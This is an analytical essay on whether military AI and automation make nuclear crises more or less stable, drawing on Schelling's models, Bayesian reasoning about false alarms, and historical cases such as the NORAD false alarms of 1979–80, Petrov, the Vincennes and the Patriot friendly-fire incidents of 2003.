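In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking. At each adjustment, its chance becomes that 2 per cent plus nine-tenths of the chance it sees in the other. The figure rises from 2 per cent to 3.8, 5.4 and then 6.9, and would level off at 20. But if *h* is 0.9, each side has a good reason to attack deliberately once the figure passes 10 per cent, which happens at the sixth adjustment. If each side added only half of the chance it saw in the other, the figure would settle at 4 per cent and neither would attack.

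The outcome therefore depends on how strong these reactions are. In Schelling's model, the process settles down if the product of the two sides' reaction rates is less than one. Nobody has measured these rates for real governments, and a government that responds to a rival's alert by checking its own equipment has a rate near zero.

Both sides usually end up with more sensitive warning systems than they would choose if they could agree. Schelling found that if both sides value peace more than winning, are equally likely to attack without cause, and have to use identical warning systems, they may do best with none. He saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side can inspect how much evidence the other's officers will demand in a future emergency. Neither side can inspect the threshold at which the other's software reports an attack either, and a technician could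 change it in seconds.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system will give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose North's system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 days without an attack. In quiet times, the chance that South attacks on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days, South would attack 100 times. The system would detect 99 of those attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

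Now suppose a crisis has raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100 a day. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about 10 false ones. The same alarm from the same machine now means about a 91 per cent chance of attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives both answers:

chance of attack after an alarm = 0.99 × prior / [0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior)]

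The prior is the probability of an attack before considering the alarm. Software that launched missiles at every alarm would ignore this probability, and in peacetime it would nearly always be launching in response to false alarms.

Whether 91 per cent is enough to launch depends on how bad each mistake would be. Schelling's general rule is to wait as long as the odds of attack are lower than the harm from attacking wrongly divided by the harm from waiting wrongly. Suppose North's missiles are on submarines, and starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as absorbing a real attack before replying. North should then wait unless the odds are above 100 to 1, and a 91 per cent chance means odds of only 10 to 1. But if its missiles stand in the open and it would lose them all by waiting, the two mistakes may look equally bad, and the same alarm would then be enough reason to launch.

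The figure of 91 per cent is uncertain because the prior is a judgement. If North's leaders believe the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will put the chance of attack after an alarm at 91 per cent when it is really 9 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the machine makes as few mistakes in a crisis as in peacetime, which seems unlikely. A frightened rival disperses its missiles, sends up aircraft and jams radars, all of which may look like preparations for an attack. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 50, an alarm would mean a 33 per cent chance of attack, even with a prior of 1 in 100.

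No one could know the detection rate very well either. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train such software on simulated attacks. North could learn from years of operation how often its system gives false alarms in quiet times, but it could never check the 99 per cent detection rate against real missiles.

A second opinion helps a lot if it is independent. Suppose North has another system, just as accurate but built on different sensors, and it detects no attack. The chance of attack in the crisis example falls from 91 per cent back to about 9. If both systems learned from the same simulations, the second report adds much less, because they may share a blind spot. Consulting a second system or a general takes time, and an army that automates its response to save those minutes gives up its easiest protection against a false alarm.

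### Two automatic responders

The two sides' reactions also multiply once shooting has begun. Suppose North's software answers any attack with 1.2 times the force it has just received, while South's answers with 1.1 times. In each round both sides reply once, so the force grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32. After nine rounds it is 12.2 times what it was at the start. If a round takes ten seconds, this growth takes 90 seconds. If each round takes six hours because people have to meet and approve it, the same growth takes 54 hours, in which the two presidents could telephone each other many times.

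The force grows because the two factors multiply to more than one, and speed does not change that. If North answered with 1.2 and South with only 0.8, each round would be 4 per cent smaller than the one before, and faster software would end the exchange sooner. Speed is dangerous because the exchange can escalate under a bad pair of rules before anyone changes them.

Automated weapons can escalate a conflict even if neither side wants them to. If both sides program their weapons to reply exactly in kind, but each side's sensors overestimate the incoming force by 15 per cent, the force grows by a factor of about 1.32 each round, in which both sides reply once. Engineers on each side could test their own system thoroughly and find nothing wrong with the rule, because the growth appears only when the two systems interact.

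Altmann and Sauer's best civilian example of such a loop developed over weeks. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. The loop ended when one of the sellers intervened. Extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the systems. Altmann and Sauer also point out that no authority can suspend a fight between states the way the stock exchange could suspend trading during the Flash Crash.

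The model is unrealistic in other ways too. A swarm has a limited number of drones, and twelve times one warning shot is only a dozen shots. Force would take 25 rounds to grow a thousandfold, a little over four minutes at ten seconds each, and could do so only if both governments had let the software use a thousand times the original force. A cap, such as never replying with more force than the first attack, would stop the growth. The loop is therefore a plausible account of how a skirmish between swarms might escalate. It is a much weaker account of how that skirmish becomes a nuclear war, because somebody would have to connect far more powerful weapons to the same rule. Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to rivals that both have autonomous weapons.

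### Threats that nobody can recall

A government may want an automatic response because nobody can stop it. Suppose North threatens nuclear war if South seizes a small island. South may not believe the threat, since carrying it out would ruin North as well. Schelling explains that a threat's credibility may depend on how much the threatener would suffer by carrying it out, and that a government can make its threats more believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down, for example by stationing troops as a tripwire.

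Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit with an imaginary doomsday machine. A computer would be connected to enough bombs to kill everyone on earth, and would set them off if an enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn did not recommend building one. He used it to show that a threat could be terrifying and entirely believable and still be unacceptable, because nobody could control it. (The Soviet Perimeter system, which by most accounts would have passed the power to launch to local commanders, was far more modest.)

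Schelling thought a government could often get its way through brinkmanship, with much less than a certainty of war. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", because the threatener creates a risk of war that it cannot fully control and leaves the rival to decide whether to live with it. Suppose, for illustration, that South would gain 10 from the island and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Any risk of war above 1 per cent would then deter South, so North needs only about a hundredth of the risk created by a machine that makes war certain.

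The machine may also increase North's losses overall. Suppose that, without it, South would have a 20 per cent chance each year of seizing an island worth 10 to North. North's average loss would be 2 a year. If North would lose 1,000 in a war, and the machine started one by mistake once in 200 years, the machine would cause an average loss of 5 a year. To come out ahead, North would need a machine that started a war by mistake less than once in 500 years, and it would have no way of testing for that.

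The threat is credible because North's president cannot back down when South tests it. This also makes the machine dangerous, because she cannot stop it from firing if the alarm is false, if a fishing fleet drifts over the line by accident, or if retaliation would no longer achieve anything.

Schelling argues that a threat works only if it includes a promise to leave the rival alone when he complies. A machine prone to false alarms undermines that promise because it can punish a rival who has complied, and a rival who expects to be punished either way has little reason to comply.

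All this assumes that South knows about the machine and believes that nobody can switch it off. Software makes this hard to prove. Altmann and Sauer, writing about how inspectors might verify a ban, note that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside. The only difference may be a software setting, and an army could change the software within minutes of an inspection. South may therefore suspect a hidden off switch and seize the island anyway. North would then have taken on the full danger of the machine but gained little credibility. Experiments can test whether people give way more readily to automated threats.

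The theory also works best when only one side commits itself. If North and South both claim the island and both build machines to defend it, each may be counting on the other to back down even though neither can.

Horowitz doubts that many leaders want such a machine, because they generally avoid limiting their own options in a conflict. He thinks the exceptions might be governments that fear a sudden attack could kill their leaders before they can respond, and dictatorships that want fewer soldiers involved in a launch because they worry the soldiers might disobey the order.

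### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI could also affect nuclear stability even if no government automates a launch. A state that can hide some of its missiles can wait out an alarm, and AI may make hiding them harder. Horowitz describes drones that keep watch over mobile missile launchers, and software that combines data from many sensors fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines.

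In Schelling's model, this raises *h*, the value of attacking by surprise. In an illustrative crisis, South has a 20 per cent chance of attacking without good reason, and a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to whichever side makes it. North scores 0.7 on average by waiting and 0.4 by attacking, so it waits. New submarine-hunting software then raises the value of North's surprise attack to 0.95. Attacking now scores 0.76, so North attacks. South can work this out, so it attacks too, and both end up with 0. North would have been better off without the software. Schelling concluded more generally that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise. The result depends on the high level of fear. If the chance of South attacking were only 2 per cent, North would wait even with the software.

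It is also far from clear that the software could do this much. The main objection in the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* is that an attacker has to find every submarine at the same time, with no margin for error. Suppose North has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of South's 50 mobile launchers. If the chances are independent, it has only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. Horowitz adds that knowing where a launcher is does not destroy it. The information has to reach a weapon and the weapon has to reach the launcher, which may have moved by then. Underwater vehicles that track submarines have little power and cannot easily communicate.

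AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* disagrees, pointing out that an attacker with working missile defences may not need to destroy every launcher. If North's defences could stop 80 per cent of the surviving missiles, and each launcher carried one missile with one warhead, North's chance of escaping without a hit would rise from 8 per cent to about 60 per cent. Both figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which it may not be. One good decoy could fool North's software everywhere, or one flaw in South's camouflage could give away every launcher.

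The optimists' argument is mostly about what would tempt an attacker. An 8 per cent chance of complete success should tempt almost nobody. But South does not know how well North's software works, and it may be frightened by a capability that North would never trust. Altmann and Sauer argue that the possibility of drone swarms attacking missiles, antennas or command posts would make nuclear rivals more nervous, even if the side with the swarms had little confidence in such a strike. The technology could therefore be dangerous even if a disarming strike would probably fail.

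AI may also help the side that hides. Geist (2023) argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his idea that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", which makes deception more effective and so allows deterrence to hold. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's book, writes that he has in mind whole systems of deception that combine tools such as AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar tricks. Geist also thinks total awareness of the battlefield is impossible in principle, because of the limits on reasoning under uncertainty.

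Geist's argument is a good answer to the fear of a disarming strike, as long as the techniques that create uncertainty are used to hide missiles. The same techniques could also fake an attack, or falsely persuade a president that her submarines were gone. South would be safer if North could not find its launchers, but both would be in more danger if neither could trust its own warning system. The argument is reassuring only if uncertainty makes leaders cautious, whereas in Schelling's model, uncertainty about what the other side will do makes them attack.

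Even a state that could protect its forces might not do so in time. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, note that work on the first of a new class of US missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class should serve until late in the century, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI finds weaknesses faster than that, the navy could not keep up. This is a worry about the future, since they know of no AI breakthrough that has yet undermined American military superiority. They propose preparing many different ways of striking back, but admit that this could set off a destabilising arms race.

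### The case that AI could make a crisis calmer

Better warning is the most convincing reason for optimism. A ballistic missile takes between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive, according to Altmann and Sauer. Suppose a missile takes 15 minutes and North's staff need 8 to confirm the launch, leaving the president 7. Software that confirmed it in 3 minutes would give her 12. Horowitz thinks this extra time could lead to slower, more careful thinking and so reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. The argument is sound if the president gets the extra minutes, but faster missiles or a general staff that decided to launch earlier could eliminate them.

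Schelling's model supports this argument in a second way. If both sides have equally good warning systems, each with a chance *R* of detecting an attack in time to spoil the surprise, the limit on tolerable fear rises from 1 − *h* to 1 − (1 − *R*)*h*. With *h* at 0.9, systems that detect half of all attacks in time raise the limit from 10 per cent to 55 per cent. Schelling suggested that the richer of two rivals might want to pay for improvements to the other's warning system. But he warned that some technical improvements would lead each side to choose a setting with more false alarms, which would leave both worse off.

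Faster detection therefore gives people more time to decide, while a faster response takes the decision away from them. But an army that buys faster detection may also feel pressed to buy faster response. Horowitz fears that if conventional war becomes much faster, governments may expect to lose before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning, or give commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his point that fighting at machine speed may bring a quick defeat as well as a quick victory. However, he also notes that war plans already allow for things going badly wrong in a conventional war, so a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence.

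Weapons without crews might also calm a crisis. If South sinks one of North's uncrewed boats, North's public has no dead sailors to avenge. But Altmann and Sauer think that because losing a drone matters less than losing a pilot, leaders may use force where they would not have risked a pilot. They also think cheap swarms that are hard to defend against would give an advantage to whoever attacks first.

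Removing crews from patrol boats probably leads to more incidents but makes each one less likely to escalate. The net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose crewed patrols lead to 10 incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating, for an average of one escalation a year. If uncrewed patrols lead to 30 incidents with a 3 per cent chance each, the average is 0.9, which is slightly safer. With 40 incidents it is 1.2, which is more dangerous. These figures are invented, and real ones cannot be derived from theory.

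More broadly, Horowitz doubts the pessimists because many of their scenarios require armies to behave foolishly. Armies want weapons that work, they test them, and they like to keep control of the most destructive ones. He still expects mistakes at certain stages. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much, and automation bias does the most harm. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match what the system can do. He thinks the danger is greatest when armies are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system but have done too little work on its reliability, so very fast or very slow technical progress might be safer than something in between.

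The last stage may be hard to reach with nuclear warning systems. Pilots learn how far to trust an autopilot because they use it every day and see when it is wrong. Officers who watch for nuclear attacks see only false alarms, if any, and never find out how the system would handle a real attack. Horowitz puts much of his hope in training, which would help, but officers would practice on the same kind of simulated attacks used to train the software.

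Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. This would explain why American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about such automation, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted. Automation could also be stabilising, since an uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for years, if its owner could keep control of it, might make a small nuclear force harder to destroy.

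If he is right, both the pessimists' concern about hidden missiles and his own optimism depend on how confident the weaker state is in its ability to retaliate. When a strong state gets better at finding submarines and launchers, its weaker rival loses confidence and has more reason to automate. The strong state could then face a less reliable machine on the other side, even if it kept people in charge of all its own weapons.

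## What past false alarms and weapon failures show

Armed forces have relied on automated warning systems since about 1960, and investigators have described some of the failures in detail. The fullest public record concerns NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. After a series of false alarms, two US senators examined its warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). They explain that it used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars on the ground that should have picked up the missile itself minutes later. Something that fools a heat sensor will rarely fool a radar at the same moment, so each could serve as a check on the other.

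Officers at four command posts discussed suspicious signals in conference calls. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine calls and another 147, nearly two a week, about possible threats to North America. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the last stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

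### Sunlight and falling rockets

Some of the false alarms came from sensors detecting something real that was not an attack. On 3 October 1979, an American radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, was phoned about it at four in the morning. According to his account, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

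The most famous alarm of this kind is also one of the most poorly documented. On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system showed one missile launching from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he told them it was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Soviet radars never confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

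The alarm came at a dangerous time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Moscow has published no inquiry, so the story depends mostly on what Petrov and his former commander told journalists after the Cold War. Petrov admitted that he had partly guessed. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody outside Russia knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

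### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On the morning of 9 November 1979, a fault in NORAD's computers caused warning screens to show a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that nothing about the pattern looked wrong and that the warning did not seem to be a local glitch, because it appeared in more than one place. UPI (2019) also reports alarms at several defence sites. But those sites all received NORAD's processed data, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

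The attack looked realistic because engineers had designed the simulation that way. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that test data had got into the live warning computers. The declassified documents in National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggest that test software was running on NORAD's computers and its simulated attack somehow moved onto the regular display. Newspapers gave a simpler explanation, that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president. Officers called off the alert when they found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

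The alarm of 3 June 1980 began with a much smaller fault, in a circuit that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. At about 2:26 a.m., the circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's officers could see no attack, but they had no display of the messages their own equipment was sending.

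Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the missile counts made no sense as an attack, and the counts differed between posts. Budura's military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), lists sudden counts such as 200 and 2,000 missiles. It also mentions a smaller version of the same fault on 28 May, six days before the 3 June alarm.

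A Pentagon duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. As part of the routine for such a conference, an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

On 6 June NORAD found the fault by running its computers in the same configuration, but the false numbers went out to the other command posts again. The White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines a second time.

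Even the date of the best-known story about these alarms is uncertain. In the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, Odom wakes the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 250 missiles are on their way, then calls back to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski believes the president will have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski plans to phone the president, Odom calls again to say that other warning systems show no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 may have come from the faulty chip that turned zeros into twos, which would point to June, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits the November alarm better.

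The November alarm had caused a stronger reaction than the June one. In June, no fighters took off, and the president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground. NORAD may have learned from the first alarm. The June data were also much easier to disbelieve because they were random, while the November data looked like a competent attack. A software error that produces plausible data is harder to detect than a broken chip that produces random data.

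Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false warnings had been. Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States came close to launching a nuclear war in June, and wrote that "the total system worked properly" because people corrected the machine. GAO thought the warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The senators also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began with a burst of bad data.

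After reading about the November false alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

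### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the episode from the ship's data tapes. The radar tracked the airliner correctly throughout, while the plane was climbing in a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code.

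Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, while he was fighting Iranian gunboats. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, thought Rogers had in practice had less than a minute to decide.

Most of the errors arose when the crew used or read their equipment. One operator checked the aircraft's identification signal with a device that stayed pointed at the airport unless he moved it by hand. It may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he reported that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Another crew member then reported several times that the aircraft was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing. The air-defence officer passed this on to Rogers without checking his own screen. The large displays that Rogers relied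 on could not show altitude in real time.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew member had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening rejects data that do not fit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the chief investigator also thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The captain's aggressiveness may have contributed too. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the ship's nickname, "robo-cruiser", partly to its technology and partly to how aggressively he handled the ship.

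A better display might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted it. He pointed out that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", because it was coming from a partly military airfield towards a ship in combat and not answering warnings. If Crowe was right, the rule for opening fire mattered more than the misread screen, and software that read the altitude correctly but followed the same rule might also have fired. However, Crowe was a navy officer judging his own service. He argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, and he did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters.

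Rogers chose to fire at what he believed was a fighter, so his intent resembles that of the officer in the earlier example who confirms a burst because his screen is wrong. Iran's government insisted that the attack was deliberate.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, killed three allied airmen. One battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, killing both men aboard. Another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar after his instruments indicated that it had locked onto his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

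A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they had to cover many missiles from around the world, including types Iraq might not have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's query. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment and could not easily ask anyone else. Its crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

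Humans had even less control on 2 April. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that false tracks made it look as if a ballistic missile was approaching. By his account, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the largely automatic way the system was operated and the training of crews to trust its software. It also stressed how many encounters there were between Patriot units and friendly aircraft. With about 60 units deployed and 41,000 coalition flights, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error would probably kill someone.

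Faults in the software, identification equipment, communications and training all contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and each might have been harmless alone. A similar combination of faults led to the *Vincennes* shootdown, although the ship's radar worked. The warning officers of 1979 and 1980 had worse data, but they could compare it with raw sensor readings and had no particular reason to expect an attack that day. When attacks are rare, an officer who disbelieves an alarm will usually be right. The crews in the Gulf and in Kuwait were at war, with about a minute to decide and little independent information. In all but perhaps one of these cases, a person could intervene between the machine and the weapon, but that person was a real safeguard only when he or she had other information to check the machine's output against.

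### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union took some of these people out of the chain of command. It built Perimeter in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone who could order retaliation. The National Security Archive calls it semi-automatic. Combined with the account in David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), its description suggests the following sequence:

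1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system, which is otherwise dormant. People take this step.
2. Equipment checks for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the leaders. This step is automatic.
3. If both conditions hold, a few officers in a deep bunker gain the authority to launch. They still have to act.
4. They launch special rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. From here on, the process is largely automatic.

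Hoffman writes that Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers, but that the leadership rejected it. Nobody can check this against Russian documents, which remain secret. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but outsiders do not know how much it has changed.

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and former missile launch officer, was uneasy that so much automation left the decision to so few people. The officers in the bunker would also have been able to check even less than the crew of a Patriot battery, since the system would give them authority only after they had lost contact with all their superiors. But Perimeter may have made a false alarm less dangerous, because a Soviet leader who trusted it could activate it and wait instead of launching before any missiles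 arrived. It could do this even while it was secret, although a secret system was useless as a threat to Washington.

### The Flash Crash as an analogy

In all these cases, the machines that failed belonged to only one side. Writers usually cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as an example of rival algorithms reacting to each other. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, published a joint report on it that September.

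They traced it to an investment company that began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the market's volume, so the program sold faster. In about four and a half minutes, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent.

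At 2:45:28 the exchange's software suspended trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover. The prices of individual shares kept swinging wildly for some minutes because many automated traders had withdrawn from the market. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The fall was not steep enough to trigger the circuit breakers for the whole market, and regulators subsequently introduced pauses for single shares.

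The selling program did exactly what its owners had told it to do, like the patrol boat that fired on a ship attempting a rescue. But the futures exchange disputed the regulators' account that the big sale was to blame, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the crash. So even in a market that records every order, people argued for years about how much of the damage was accidental.

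The analogy is good evidence that separate programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted. It gives much less reason to think that such programs could be stopped in a naval conflict. A five-second pause worked in the market because every order passed through the exchange, and exchanges can also cancel bad trades afterwards. No equivalent authority can halt two navies, and a sinking can't be reversed. If North programmed its boats to hold fire for five seconds each time the two sides fired on each other, South could use the five seconds to sink them. Both sides would need to pause, and neither could easily prove to the other that it would.

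### Can organisations learn to prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

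Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work every day with few disasters. They credited constant training, duplicate equipment and staff, a habit of learning from small mistakes, and leaders who put safety first. People usually call this the high-reliability view.

Scott Sagan tested both ideas on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view. Test data confused American warning officers again 17 years later, at NORAD. Sagan thought officials learned little because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or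 a careless technician. He also warned that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have ended worse if relations with Moscow had been more tense, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

Those alarms closely fit Perrow's point about safeguards. The November alarm came from a software test, the 3 June alarm from messages meant to check the communication lines, and the 6 June alarm from the search for the fault behind the 3 June alarm.

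But NORAD did learn from its false alarms. It spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that engineers no longer tested software on the live system. It changed the line-check messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor readings before sending crews to their bombers. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had continued despite these changes. Blair found that the warning systems went on failing after 1980, but that the failures no longer set off alerts. NORAD seems to have got better at keeping errors from leading to action than at preventing errors, and the former matters more for crisis stability.

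The lesson drawn from one accident can also help cause the next. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 American sailors. The navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The crew of the *Vincennes* went to the Gulf the following year with that lesson in mind.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applies Perrow's theory to military AI. He expects many military uses of AI to remain vulnerable to normal accidents, and concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. The Patriot cases support his view, but the NORAD cases only partly support it, because people there had the time and data to overrule the machine and did so.

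### How far the record can be trusted

Only a few false alarms are well documented, and nearly all of those are American, probably more because the United States has been open about them than because it has been careless. The record also includes only alarms that people survived, since one that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to report it. If each of the four American alarms that reached a threat assessment conference had carried a 1 in 5 chance of nuclear war, the world would still have come through all four about 41 per cent of the time. Their harmless ending is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger was.

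The machines were also much simpler than those armies are now buying, although NORAD's system in 1981 already had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. After the June 1980 false alarms, engineers could check over 3,000 wires and trace the fault to a single chip. Patriot's criteria were written down, so a board of inquiry could read them and judge them too broad, but a learned classifier has no such list. Persi Paoli and colleagues worry about systems that their operators know too little about, and the old cases probably understate that problem.

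These incidents do not show, however, that people are more reliable than machines. Petrov and the officers at NORAD rejected false alarms, but the crew of the *Vincennes* reported that an aircraft was descending when their computers showed no descent. A machine reading the same data would have got the altitude right. Whether it would have held its fire depends on its instructions for an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer.

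## What wargames and surveys with people found

Past accidents show what particular crews did with particular machines, but they are much weaker evidence of how officers would behave with the software that armies are buying now. Nobody wants to learn this in a real crisis, so researchers use fictional ones. In a wargame, players act as commanders or governments and work through a fictional conflict together. In a survey experiment, each person reads a short scenario alone and answers questions about it. Either method becomes a proper experiment if the researcher writes two versions that differ in one detail and randomly assigns people to them. Any difference in the responses then comes from that detail or from chance.

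### After the loss of a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents may have differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, designed a wargame in which only the aircraft changed.

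His 28 players had military experience and worked in seven teams, acting as planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down a US reconnaissance plane over an American ally's territory. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for its commander.

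None of the four drone teams proposed a military strike, while all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. The other three teams chose their targets with some care, and one settled on a single missile site. But two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, which could easily have led to more fighting.

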